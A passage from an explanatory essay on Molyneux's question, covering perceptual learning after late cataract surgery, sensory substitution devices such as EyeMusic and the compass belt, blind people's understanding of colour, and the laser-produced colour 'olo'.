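*Is Molyneux's question really about multisensory integration?* (2025) argues instead that the question is about whether perception is inherently multisensory, not whether the ideas behind it are innate. Sight and touch might represent shape in the same code from birth, yet a newly sighted person could still fail if nothing connected the two senses. A yes answer therefore requires both a common code and connections between the senses. Nicholas Altieri had similarly argued in *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question* that someone who believes in innate concepts need not predict success, and Schwenkler endorsed this point in a 2015 commentary on the article.

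The 2025 paper recommends testing other pairs of senses and using established measures of how the senses work together. Cue combination is an obvious candidate. In *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation* (2021), Senna, Andres and colleagues studied it in people who gained sight late. These people began to combine sight and touch soon after surgery, and some reached the best possible precision within years. Their performance depended on their experience and how sharp their sight was.

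Such tests would be informative but would not replace Molyneux's. Long before they can combine cues well, ordinary children can recognise by sight a toy they have felt. A newly sighted person might likewise identify the cube at once and still take years to combine its look and feel efficiently.

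## What can late-gained sight still learn, and what stays impaired?

Some people who gain sight years after birth eventually combine it very well with touch, but other difficulties last much longer. People born with cataracts often have trouble recognising faces for life, even if they had surgery as small children. This may be because they missed a sensitive period for this ability, or it may be because of poor eyesight.

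### Separating a sensitive period from poor eyesight

To show that an ability has a sensitive period, researchers have to restore the missing experience and find that the ability still doesn't develop normally. Cataract surgery makes this test possible. But people who have the surgery late usually see less sharply than others, and many have nystagmus, so a patient might fail to recognise a face only because it looks blurred.

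Brigitte Röder's team at the University of Hamburg works with the LV Prasad Eye Institute in Hyderabad and often compares three groups of people. People in the congenital group were born with dense cataracts in both eyes and saw no patterns until surgery. People in the developmental group could see patterns as babies, but cataracts later damaged their sight. The third group has always had normal sight. If both cataract groups do badly, poor eyesight is a likely explanation. If only the congenital group does badly, the lack of early vision is more likely to be the cause.

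This reasoning works best when the two cataract groups see equally well, but often they don't. In *Audiovisual spatial recalibration but not integration is shaped by early sensory experience* (Bruns, Li and colleagues, 2022), acuity ranged from about 20/32 to 20/390 in the congenital group and from about 20/18 to 20/85 in the developmental group. Some researchers therefore also blur sighted people's vision to match a patient's. This controls for how well the patient sees during the test, but not for habits formed over years of poor sight.

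### Form and faces

M.M., who saw a cube in a line drawing only when the drawing moved, could see until he was three. Fine and colleagues reported in 2003 that, soon after his operation, he perceived colour and motion normally and had only modest difficulty with simple shapes. But he was severely impaired with complex shapes, objects and faces, and brain scans showed no part of his visual cortex that responded selectively to faces or objects. Three years of sight were apparently enough to establish colour and motion vision permanently, but not object recognition. His case alone cannot show whether that ability never matured or faded during forty years of blindness.

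Motion may also help newly sighted people learn to see objects in still scenes. Ostrovsky and colleagues argued in 2009 that motion teaches people where objects begin and end. Their patients took each shaded face of a cube for a separate object. Suppose a newly sighted woman looks at a spotted cow in front of a fence. She sees dozens of edges and can't tell which belong to the cow. When the cow walks, its spots move together and the fence stays still. The patients could use shared movement like this early on, and over the following months they also got better at picking out objects in still pictures.

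Some ways of grouping the parts of a picture seem to depend more on early vision. When four black discs, each with a wedge cut out, are suitably arranged, most people see the edges of a white square between them, although no edges are drawn there. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* (Pant, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2021) recounts that people who had spent more than their first five or six months without sight were worse at seeing such illusory contours. McKyton and colleagues extended this finding in 2015 to patients who had surgery after the age of five. But Gandhi and colleagues found that patients saw two classic illusions, in which equally long lines appear to differ in length, within 48 hours of surgery, so early vision is evidently not necessary for every effect of a shape's surroundings.

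Faces are harder to learn. In *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex after restoring sight*, Rączy, Linke and colleagues (2025) scanned people while they watched or listened to short clips of faces, scenes, body parts and other objects. The eight patients had gained sight between the ages of 6 and 48 months, and the participants were 42 years old on average, according to Padikkal (2025) in *Sight and Sound*. Parts of the visual cortex that normally respond more strongly to faces than to other things showed this difference much less in the patients than in eight sighted people, even though the patients had seen faces every day for decades. The two groups showed no major difference in their responses to scenes, bodies and objects.

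The same areas can respond to sounds in people born blind. Rączy and colleagues found signs that activity linked to the sound of a category helped the patients' brains respond to its appearance. Researchers had reason to suspect instead that hearing might leave these areas less able to process sight. If hearing does help, years of recognising things by ear may make it easier to learn to recognise them by sight.

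In *Impaired rapid neural face categorization after reversing long-lasting congenital blindness*, Ossandón, Rossion and colleagues (2025) found a partial recovery with a faster test. They showed people six images a second, every fifth one a face, and looked for brain activity that repeated at the same rate as the faces. The patients' brains responded to the faces, but more weakly and later than those of the comparison groups.

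A larger scanning study, *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation* (Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues, 2025), found no such impairment in 14 adults who had cataracts as babies. Their early visual cortex, which handles details such as fine lines, still worked differently from that of sighted people. But their later visual areas distinguished faces, bodies, houses, tools and words as well as sighted people's did. When the researchers blurred the pictures for other sighted people, both stages worked less well, so the patients' later areas worked better than their eyesight alone would predict.

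The length of deprivation may explain the disagreement. The patients in Mattioni's study had gone without sight for at most 143 days, whereas Rączy's had all gone without it for at least six months. The trouble with illusory contours also appeared after five or six months. The cutoff for gaining sight and still developing normal face areas may therefore be about five months of age. This estimate is rough because the groups were small and the researchers could not choose when a child had surgery.

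### Seen size, felt weight and grip

Adding sight to a judgement people already make by touch may be easier. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one usually feels heavier, which is called the size-weight illusion. Pant and colleagues placed plastic cubes on people's palms and asked how heavy each one felt. The cubes were 5, 7.5 or 10 centimetres wide and weighed either 350 or 700 grams. Seven people born with dense cataracts had the illusion as strongly as nine people with later or partial cataracts and ten sighted people.

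Touch could have produced the illusion, because the patients could feel how big the cubes were and two people blind from birth also had it. Pant and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which people lifted the cubes by a ribbon, so only sight could tell them the size. The illusion was weaker for everyone, but it was as strong in six patients, who had gained their sight between about two and 23 years earlier, as in a group of sighted people. Since the illusion is involuntary and makes judgements of weight less accurate, this suggests that a sense gained late can influence a judgement without the person intending it.

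Sight may have less influence on how people grip objects. Senna, Piller and colleagues (2024), in *Multisensory training improves the development of spatial cognition after sight restoration*, asked 18 Ethiopian children and adolescents to pick up three objects that weighed the same but had different widths. Sighted people apply more force to a wider object because they expect it to be heavier. The patients did this only slightly, although they had been able to see for months or years. Seen size may therefore affect how heavy an object feels long before it properly guides a person's grip, but nobody has yet tested both effects in the same patients.

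### Five days of training

Senna's group also tried to improve the patients' sense of space. For five days, the children played games for up to an hour and a half a day with devices that linked movement to sound and light. One was a bracelet that beeped and lit up as the wearer moved her arm. While one child wore it, the others tried to locate or reach for the signal. Most of the patients' scores improved:

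| Task | Before training | After training | Sighted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to a flash of light (error) | 1.6 cm | 1.0 cm | 0 cm |
| Point to a sound (error) | 11.9 cm | 9.5 cm | 12.2 cm |
| Judge whether a sound was nearer the one before or after it (smallest reliable difference) | 11.4° | 4.6° | 4.2° |
| Walk blindfolded to where a sound had been (error) | 40 cm | 26 cm | 33 cm |
| Walk a short way and back with eyes open (time) | 2.4 s | 1.6 s | 1.4 s |

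Their grip did not improve. The researchers point out that the children always managed to pick up the objects in the games, so they got no feedback when they used the wrong amount of force. Such feedback might have helped.

Before the training, patients who had been able to see for longer did no better on most tasks. Five days of suitable practice then removed much of their difficulty, which could easily have been taken for permanent damage. Lack of improvement in everyday life is therefore weak evidence for a sensitive period unless patients have also had a chance to practise the specific skill.

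Four blind children who trained with sound alone made broadly similar gains, though the result is less certain in so small a group. Linking a signal to movement may therefore have mattered more than seeing the signal. Nine other blind or low-vision children who did their schools' usual exercises did not improve, so taking the tests twice is less likely to explain the gains, but untrained cataract patients would have been a better comparison group. Six patients trained for another five days and took the tests again 50 days later. They had kept most of their gains, but their accuracy in walking to a sound had returned to its earlier level.

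### Correcting a reach

Sighted people who put on prism goggles usually correct their reaches within a few attempts. In *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts* (2022), Senna, Piller and colleagues tested this in 20 Ethiopian patients who had cataract surgery between the ages of 5 and 19. The goggles made the target appear about 11.3 degrees to the right of its actual position. A screen hid the patients' arms as they pointed, and only the fingertip came into view at the end, so they could use an error to correct the next attempt but not the current one. Patients who had truly recalibrated would miss in the opposite direction when the goggles came off.

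Senna and colleagues combined both effects in one score. If $e$ is the person's average error on the last three attempts with the prisms and $a$ is the average error in the opposite direction on the first three attempts without them, the score is

$$R = \frac{(11.31 - e) + a}{2 \times 11.31}.$$

The score is 0 for no recalibration and 1 for complete recalibration. Someone who still missed by 4 degrees with the prisms on, and then by 6 degrees the other way, would score 0.59.

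The patients scored 0.30 on average. Sighted people of the same age scored 0.69, or 0.57 when a filter blurred their view to match a patient's eyesight, so blur explained only part of the difference. Four patients could see well enough to take the test before surgery. A few days after the operation, their eyesight was about twice as sharp, but they recalibrated no better.

Thirteen patients took the test again 4 to 16 months later, and their average score rose from 0.24 to 0.41, although their eyesight had not improved significantly. To estimate how long recovery takes, Senna and colleagues fitted this curve to the scores, where $t$ is the number of years since surgery:

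$$R(t) = 0.57\left(1 - e^{-bt}\right).$$

The best estimate of $b$ was 1.5, which gives a score of 0.44 after one year and 0.54 after two. The claim that patients take about two years to catch up with sighted people whose view is blurred is based on this estimate. But the plausible values of $b$ ran from about 0.5 to 2.5, so getting 95% of the way there could take from just over one year to almost six. The curve also can't show that patients eventually reach 0.57, because the researchers assumed they would when they built it. The repeat tests are better evidence of improvement, though the gain was only just significant in a test that looked for change in one direction.

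### When sound corrects sight

Bruns and colleagues studied recalibration between sight and hearing in 11 people born with cataracts, who had surgery at ages ranging from 5 months to 33 years. Participants sat in front of four loudspeakers, each with a red light on top. When a sound and a light come from slightly different places, people tend to hear the sound closer to the light, much as they hear a ventriloquist's voice coming from the dummy. The patients did this as much as sighted people did. They also seemed to take into account how likely the light and the sound were to belong together.

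The researchers then kept the light 10 degrees to one side of the sound throughout a block of trials. Afterwards, both patients and sighted people judged sounds presented alone to be shifted toward the side where the lights had been. Only the patients also judged lights presented alone to be shifted toward the side where the sounds had been. So in the patients, sight recalibrated hearing, as it normally does, but hearing also recalibrated sight.

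Bruns and colleagues suggest that the brain forms additional connections during early blindness and keeps them after surgery. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* supports this idea with recordings from 14 patients. A sound still altered the first response of their visual cortex an average of 14 years after surgery. But the ventriloquism experiment gives weaker evidence for an effect of early blindness. The patients differed significantly from sighted people but not from people whose cataracts had developed later, and the second comparison is the one that tests for a sensitive period. A Bayesian analysis of all three groups slightly favoured no difference.

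### Crossed hands

If you cross your arms and someone taps both hands in quick succession, it can be hard to tell which tap came first. A touch on the right hand usually comes from the right, and sighted people seem to link it with the right side of space even when the hand is on the left. This link usually helps, but it causes mistakes when the arms are crossed. Crossing the arms doesn't make the task harder for people born blind, but it does for people who lost their sight after childhood.

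Two earlier patients, who gained sight at the ages of two and seven, also did equally well with crossed and uncrossed hands, even after years of sight. Children who had surgery in their first five months did worse with their hands crossed, as sighted people usually do. Early vision therefore seemed necessary, but it was unclear for what. The patient who gained sight at two did link touch with visual space in another task, in which lights distracted him from touches on his crossed hands.

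Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, tested 19 people who were born with dense cataracts and had surgery between the ages of 2 months and 21 years. They also tested 13 people who developed cataracts in childhood, and sighted people of matching ages. Small devices briefly vibrated against each participant's index fingers, one after the other, and the participant lifted the heel on the side where the first vibration occurred. If her right hand was on the left and felt the first vibration, she had to lift her left heel.

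One experiment used only vibrations, 45 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds apart. In the other, a quarter of the trials had two vibrations, and the rest had either two sounds or a sound and a vibration, in random order. The sounds came from loudspeakers beside the hands, so on most trials participants had to keep track of where things were in the space around them. Twelve of the people born with cataracts took part in the first experiment and 14 in the second, including seven who did both.

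In the experiment with only vibrations, crossing their hands made the sighted group significantly worse but made no significant difference to the people born with cataracts. In the mixed experiment, crossing their hands made both groups worse at judging pairs of vibrations, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. People whose cataracts had developed in childhood showed the effect in both experiments. Crossing the hands did not affect judgements of two sounds, so awkward posture alone does not explain the effect.

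Badde and colleagues conclude that people can develop the ability to link touch with visual space without early vision, but need early vision to do so automatically. Someone has the ability if she can use the link when a task calls for it. The clearest sign that it is automatic is that she uses it even when it makes her do worse, as in the Stroop effect. When the task involved only vibrations, sighted people could not ignore the link, although it caused mistakes, while the people born with cataracts could ignore it and so avoided the usual drop in performance.

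In the mixed experiment, however, nobody told them to apply the link to pairs of vibrations, and doing so hurt their performance there too, so they were probably not choosing to use it. Their deficit may therefore have been narrower than a general lack of automaticity. They did not apply the link by default, but once the sounds had triggered it, they seemed unable to stop applying it in trials where it hurt their performance.

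The comparison between the two experiments has some weaknesses. Most of the patients did only one of them, and those who did both always did the vibration-only one first. The mixed experiment also took about an hour, at least twice as long, and had no gaps longer than 240 milliseconds. The main text gives no separate test of whether the change of context affected people born with cataracts more than sighted people, which would be the most direct evidence for the conclusion. Testing the same patients on both versions in random order, with the same gaps, would settle much of this.

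Children with normal sight don't usually show the effect until they are about six, yet some of the patients had surgery long before that age and still lacked it. Psychologists call it a sleeper effect when missing an early experience disrupts an ability that normally appears later. Early vision may prepare connections that the child uses only years afterwards. Age at surgery made no clear difference in Badde's study, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that surgery within five months was soon enough.

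Patients may show a similar gap between ability and habit when they look at people. Big Think's *When the blind gain sight, the brain rewires* reports a researcher's observation that newly sighted children could look at faces when told to, but mostly looked at hands. Naveh, Attias and colleagues (2025) found in *Expert-level understanding of social scenes requires early visual experience* that children who gained sight late were worse at understanding social scenes and body language. If these children rarely look at faces unprompted, some of their difficulty may come from missing cues rather than being unable to interpret them.

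### Would healthy adults face the same limits?

Most of these patients were children or adolescents. Some studies included adults, but people tested as adults may have gained sight much earlier. Rączy's patients, for example, were middle-aged when tested but had started to see as babies or toddlers. The few people in Bruns's and Pant's studies who gained sight as adults are the most similar to adult device users, and their results don't suggest that combining the senses becomes impossible after adolescence.

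A healthy adult who puts on a compass belt has also not been through years of visual deprivation. People born with cataracts still have an unusually thick visual cortex after surgery, according to research that Badde and colleagues cite. *Individuals born with congenital cataracts exhibit both persisting impairment and considerable recovery* reports both lasting damage and repair in the fibres that connect brain areas. The belt wearer can already correct her reach within a few attempts when prisms shift what she sees, so there is no reason to expect her to take two years to learn that skill again.

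A wearer who grew up with sight may have another advantage. She already links touches on her body with the space around her automatically, so a buzz at her left hip may immediately suggest something on her left. A wearer who has been blind from birth may make this link only when the situation encourages it. Nobody has tested whether this difference affects how well people learn to use the belt, but researchers could compare the two groups on the crossed-hands task before training them.

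On the other hand, nobody has worn a compass belt since infancy. If a signal generally needs early experience to affect people by default, adults might become skilled with a device without ever using it as automatically as their natural senses. The NaviEar results would fit this prediction, but the size-weight illusion is a counterexample, because late-gained sight affected the patients' judgements whether they wanted it to or not. Newly sighted people also get far more practice than most device users. Someone who keeps her eyes open for 14 hours a day gets about 10,000 hours of visual experience in two years.

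Badde's experiments also suggest a better way to test device users. Witzel and colleagues looked for automatic use of the NaviEar mostly in tasks that involved the device alone, and found little. They could mix those trials with others in which people locate ordinary sights and sounds. If a misleading signal from the device then began to bias users' answers, that would show the users had learned more than the original tests could detect.

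## Do new channels give new concepts or only new access to old ones?

If a belt wearer could not help being misled by a false signal, she would have passed a hard test of automaticity. But she would still be responding to north, which she learned about at school. A sceptic could build a general argument on cases like hers:

1. A device takes information that an eye, a compass or some other instrument could gather, and puts it into a new code.
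2. The properties that users learn to detect, such as shape, layout and direction, are ones they could already think about.
3. Someone who gains a new way to detect a property she could already think about has not gained a new concept.

If all three premises are true, the devices have given people new access to old concepts but no new concepts. Philosophers would call this argument deflationary because it accepts the experimental results but draws a more modest conclusion from them. Deroy and Auvray's comparison with reading suggests the same conclusion, since a child who learns to read gains a second way to access words she already understands.

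### Could users already think about what they detect?

The premise about codes is true but proves little. Eyes also recode information when they turn light into nerve signals, and nobody thinks this stops babies from gaining concepts by looking. A new code can also make something easier to notice. For example, a user of the vibrating chair can feel an object's image shrink as the object moves away, which ordinary touch never let her do.

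The evidence better supports the claim that users could already think about what they detect. Some blind people had to handle cut-out letters before they could identify letters in the chair, and one belt wearer needed a long explanation of the compass directions. *Congenitally blind adults can learn to identify face-shapes via auditory sensory substitution* describes a less familiar task, in which people learned to tell faces apart by sound and generalised some of the features they had learned. But they would already have known roughly how the eyes, nose and mouth are arranged from touching their own faces.

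But the researchers chose these properties because people already understood them, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. A direct test would use a property that participants had never considered. For example, a vibrating ring could signal how strongly a surface reflects ultraviolet light, without the experimenters explaining what the signal meant. After some weeks, participants might correctly sort new stones and flowers and make predictions about them, without a name for what they were detecting.

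The sceptic might reply that participants could think about the property from the start, as "whatever makes the ring buzz". That would make the premise true, but only trivially, because a phrase like this can pick out any property, even one a person knows nothing else about.

### Recognising something one already understood

Some people who already understood a property still seemed to learn something when they perceived it. The blind psychologist in the vibrating chair had taught the rule linking size and distance for years before he perceived its effect himself. Most of König's belt wearers reported a new perception of space, although they already knew what north was. A sceptic can say they gained only a new way of recognising something they already understood.

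That description is probably right, but a new way of recognising something can be enough for a new perceptual concept. Someone who knows about a property only from books can't recognise it by perceiving it. If she learns to recognise it this way, including in new instances, and can reason with what she perceives, she has gained a perceptual concept, even though she could already think about the property.

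It is less clear that these people did so. White and colleagues recorded the psychologist's moment of insight, but not what he could do with it later. Some belt wearers said they noticed how objects lined up with the compass directions, which sounds like recognition in new instances, but nobody tested this. The deflationary argument works better for shape. A blind person who learns to hear a square with The vOICe could already recognise squares by touch, so she has gained a second way to access a perceptual concept she had before.

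Whether a new way of detecting a property can bring a new concept depends partly on how we count concepts. If the property alone determines the concept, "water" and "H₂O" express the same concept, and the sceptic's last premise, that a new way of detecting a property brings no new concept, is true by definition. If the way a person thinks of the property also matters, the two terms express different concepts, because someone can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H₂O. The premise then looks false for anyone who goes from knowing about a property to recognising it. Since this is partly a choice about words, it is more useful to ask what the new sense lets a person do that she couldn't do before.

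### Hearing red as an organ

Colour is a harder case than shape because sight is the only natural sense that detects it. A person born blind can feel that a tomato is round, but she has to ask someone whether it is red.

EyeMusic, which Levy-Tzedek and colleagues developed, lets her find out by listening. It represents position and brightness in the same way as The vOICe, but it also sorts each pixel into one of six colours. White sounds like a choir, red sounds like an organ, and green, blue and yellow each have their own instrument, while black is silent. The version they tested had only 40 by 24 pixels, to avoid overwhelming the listener with notes. In an earlier study, 21 of 23 people found EyeMusic more pleasant to listen to than The vOICe.

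Levy-Tzedek and colleagues gave the letter E test to 13 blind people, 10 of them blind from birth, and 10 blindfolded sighted people. Everyone first had about 22 minutes of instruction, and 10 of the blind participants had already trained for about 4 to 80 hours. The letter was all white in one version, while in the other its long stroke was red and its three limbs were white. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

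| Letter size | All white | Red and white |
|---|---|---|
| 20/800 | 88% | 96% |
| 20/600 | 23% | 70% |
| 20/500 | 23% | 72% |
| 20/400 | 24% | 36% |

The smallest letter that people could judge better than chance was half as big when it had two colours. Blind and sighted people did about equally well, except that sighted people did slightly better with the two largest letters.

This is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that anyone had learned to perceive colour. The long stroke was always red, so a listener only had to notice whether the organ came before, after, above or below the choir. By a rough calculation, the 20/500 letter was little more than one pixel wide, so listeners can't have been hearing the shape of an E. Any two instruments that were easy to tell apart would have helped as much, even if nobody had mentioned colour. One woman blind from birth aptly said the colour worked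 like a highlighter.

Picking out an object by its colour is closer to what sighted people do. Henry Ford Health's *Sensory Substitution Devices* includes a picture of a user taking a red apple from among green ones. Someone who can do this reliably with new objects, and can infer that green tomatoes need another week to ripen, has much of what a perceptual concept of red requires. As with the belt, it remains unclear whether the user is perceiving something about the apple or hearing an organ and remembering which colour it stands for.

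The code also leaves out most of the relations between colours. Bedny and Kim point out in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues* that colour is both categorical and continuous, so one red fruit can be redder than another. EyeMusic keeps the categories but plays every red on the same organ. An orange object has to be played on one of the five instruments, so a listener can't hear that its colour lies between red and yellow. A more elaborate code could blend instruments to convey this, although designers don't even agree on which instrument should represent which colour. Of the systems that Spence and Di Stefano (2026) compare in *Aligning sensations*, one uses an oboe for red and another uses a violin.

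### What people born blind know about colour

Locke would probably have said that EyeMusic's users still had no idea of red. He thought that people can get a simple idea, such as a colour or a taste, only by experiencing it, not by having it explained. In a story that Spence and Di Stefano quote, a blind man studies hard and announces that he finally understands what scarlet is. He says it is like the sound of a trumpet. An EyeMusic user who said that red was like the sound of an organ would seem to make the same mistake.

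Blind people know more about colour than Locke expected. He thought that a blind man who heard that marigolds were yellow might take the word to refer to their texture. But *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports that even young blind children understand that only the eyes can perceive colour, and that blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue.

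Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University asked where such knowledge comes from. The obvious answer is that blind people remember what sighted people tell them. If so, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe.

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested this with 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults in the laboratory, with another 35 sighted people taking part online. Among other tasks, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, first by one feature and then by another. The cards were in Braille for the blind group and in print for the sighted group. The researchers also asked participants to describe their piles, and used the sighted group's answers to measure how easy each feature was to put into words. Their measure, Simpson's Diversity Index, has the standard form

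$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of descriptions and $n_i$ is the number that use word $i$. It gives the chance that two descriptions picked at random use the same word. If eight people out of ten call an elephant grey and two call it brown, the index is 58/90, or 0.64.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily sighted people put it into words (index) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
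| How closely the two groups' sorting matched (correlation) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

Colour was by far the easiest feature to describe, but the two groups agreed on it least. Sighted people consistently grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink. The blind group's sorting showed no such clusters.

Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. A person who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings. This works well for shape and texture, which related animals often share, but badly for colour. When participants sorted animals into piles by colour, the blind group's piles weakly followed evolutionary relationships (a correlation of 0.21), whereas the sighted group's did not (0.03). One would expect this if blind participants were guessing that related animals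 have similar colours.

The experiment doesn't rule out learning from descriptions, because the index measures how well people agree on a word when asked, not how often they say it. Sighted people may rarely mention that swans are white, because everyone around them can see it.

Someone who doesn't know the colour of a flamingo lacks a fact about flamingos, which one sentence could supply, but may still understand colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, therefore looked at how people reason about colour. Judy Kim reports, in a summary that appears in New Savanna's *Theories of color among blind people* (2021), that blind adults again showed low agreement about the usual colours of things such as strawberries and stop signs. But they and sighted people made the same predictions about the colours of objects they had never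 come across.

Both groups based these predictions on whether an object was natural or made by people, and whether its colour mattered to its function. The same reasoning applies to familiar objects. The National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* (2021) reports that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Two stop signs should match because drivers need to recognise them, whereas two coffee mugs can be any colour.

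The participants can't have been repeating memorised facts, because nobody could have told them what colour the new objects were. Kim and her colleagues conclude that people develop an "intuitive theory" of colour whether or not they have ever seen any. They add that people may learn this theory more easily than the arbitrary fact that a particular thing is red. Locke seems to have had this the wrong way round, at least if he expected a blind person to learn isolated facts about colour but not how it works.

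People also seem to learn some of colour's looser associations through language. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people who had been blind since early in life judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

### What is still missing?

Blind and sighted people differ somewhat in how they use what they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when they sorted them into groups. Badde found something similar with touch after late-gained sight, where people had an ability but did not use it by default. The sorting result has a simpler explanation, though, which is that colour is not much use for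 sorting fruit if you choose it by feel rather than by looking.

Sighted and blind people also differed in a brain-scanning experiment described in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, in which they judged how similar pairs of colour words were. The similarity between colours affected activity in part of the visual cortex in sighted people, and in language areas in blind people. But *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports no especially large difference between the groups for words such as "flash" and "sparkle", which also describe things only the eyes can detect. So sighted people don't seem to need visual areas for every purely visual concept.

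Someone blind from birth most obviously lacks the ability to tell what colour something is. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts gives the example of a man blind from birth who wants his shirt to match his trousers. He may know a good deal about which colours go together and what people will think if his clothes clash, but he can't tell from that which shirt he is holding. With EyeMusic he could find out, at least for black and the five colours that the device represents with instruments. He could then use what he already knows about colour to reason about the shirt and act on it, but he still would not know what red looks like.

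Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary concerns this last gap. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would obviously learn something. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that there must be other facts as well. He later changed his mind about that conclusion, but philosophers still argue about what Mary gains.

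David Lewis thought that when Mary leaves her black-and-white room and sees red, she learns no new facts but gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red. Other philosophers think she gains a new concept of a property she already knew about. The two views have much the same consequence for the deflationary argument. Mary could think about red in great detail before she left, and afterwards she can recognise it by looking, so on either view she gains a perceptual concept. If that counts as a new concept, the argument's last premise is false.

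Using EyeMusic would not have given Mary in advance what she gains when she first sees red. Suppose she had used it in her room for years, with a camera pointing outside, and could easily pick out red tomatoes by ear. If she then took off the headphones and looked at a red tomato and a green one of the same size, she could not work out which was which from the organ sound that had stood for red. This is a version of Molyneux's question for colour, and it seems to have a clearer answer than the original. The look and feel of a cube both involve corners, but the sound of an organ and the look of a red tomato have no such feature in common. Spence and Di Stefano raise a similar question, whether someone who gained sight would pick scarlet as the colour that goes with the sound of a trumpet, and know of no research on it.

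Thomas Nagel argued in his 1974 essay about bats that even a complete description of how they navigate by echoes could leave us not knowing what it is like for the bat. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use to a person born blind. But he suggested that the structure of perception might be easier to describe, even though something would be left out.

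The research with people born blind fits this suggestion quite well. They learn that red is close to orange, that the hues form a circle, and that colour matters more for some things than for others, all of which is structure. They lack an experience to go with it. A device doesn't automatically provide the right experience either. Negen's participants learned to judge distance from something like an echo, as a bat does, but they heard a click, as people do, rather than having the bat's experience.

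### A colour outside the natural range

People born blind can have a rich concept of colour without having seen any. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) may describe the reverse, a new percept without a new concept.

People with ordinary colour vision have three types of cone cell in the retina, called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. Every wavelength that activates M cones also activates at least one of the other two types, so natural light never sends the brain a signal from M cones alone. Fong and colleagues set out to produce such a signal artificially.

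The researchers first mapped a small patch of each participant's retina and identified the type of each of its 1,000 to 2,000 cones. They then tracked the eye's tiny movements and aimed about 100,000 very weak laser pulses a second at chosen cones. Each participant looked at a fixed point and saw a coloured square off to one side, a little less than twice as wide as the full moon. When the laser targeted only M cones, the square had a colour the researchers named "olo". The name comes from 0, 1, 0, the ideal levels of activity in the L, M and S cones.

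Five people took part and made 222 colour matches between them. They saw the laser's square alternate with one whose colour they could adjust until the two looked the same. The most important comparison used light of nearly a single wavelength, which gives the purest colours that natural light can produce. Even the best teal was too pale to match olo. Every participant in this comparison had to add white light to olo before the two squares looked alike:

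$$\text{olo} + \text{white} = \text{purest natural teal}, \quad\text{so}\quad \text{olo} = \text{purest natural teal} - \text{white}.$$

No mixture of lights can contain a negative amount of white, so olo lies outside the range of colours that natural light can produce. Participants also rated its saturation, or purity, at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength colours of the same hue.

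A control condition makes it hard to dismiss this as imagination. On randomly chosen trials, the researchers aimed each pulse about two cones away from its target, and the square then looked roughly the ordinary colour of the laser. In another test, participants had to say which way a red line was tilted on an olo background. They could do this when the aim was accurate, but could only guess when it was not.

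Still, this is a very small sample. Three of the five participants were co-authors who knew the purpose of the study, though not which condition they were seeing, and the other two worked in a laboratory that took part. The colour was also far from pure olo. The researchers estimate that only a third of the light that the cones captured reached the intended ones, and that neighbouring cones caught the rest. M cones made up 32% of one participant's cones. If the stray light spread evenly, as their model assumes, the amount reaching each M cone, compared with each of the others, would be about

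$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \div 0.32 + \tfrac{2}{3}}{\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 2.6.$$

So the M cones were getting only two or three times as much light as their neighbours, but that was evidently enough to produce a colour outside the natural range.

Other vision scientists accept the technical achievement but question the word "new". According to The Independent, John Barbur said that olo was just a more saturated green. John Mollon, in Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), calls it a teal more saturated than any we normally meet, and doubts the claim that nobody had seen it before. Staring at a colour makes its opposite look more vivid afterwards, so a person who stared at the right colour and then looked at a blue-green light might see something similar. Fong and colleagues object that such effects fade quickly and are hard to measure. Mollon's suggestion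 can still be tested, and a good match would mean that people could have seen olo long before anyone built the laser.

The critics are right that olo is not a new hue. Participants called it "teal" or "green, a little blue", and Ren Ng, a co-author and participant, said on Science Friday's *A Precisely Pointed Laser Allows People To See New Color 'Olo'* (2025) that he could name it straight away. It still seems fair to call olo a new percept, as a note higher than any you had heard would be. Because it was an extreme value on a scale that participants' brains already used, they needed no training to see it and could recognise it with a concept they already had. Wearers of the compass belt, by contrast, have no existing experience of north for a stronger signal to extend.

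Ng's group is now trying to use the laser to add a colour signal in people who can't distinguish red from green. These people often have only two working types of cone, and the laser could treat some of their cones as if they belonged to the missing type. There is some reason to think this could work. Ng mentions colour-blind squirrel monkeys that received a third light-sensitive pigment through gene therapy as adults and apparently began to pass colour tests they had always failed. Unlike the monkeys, people could describe what they saw.

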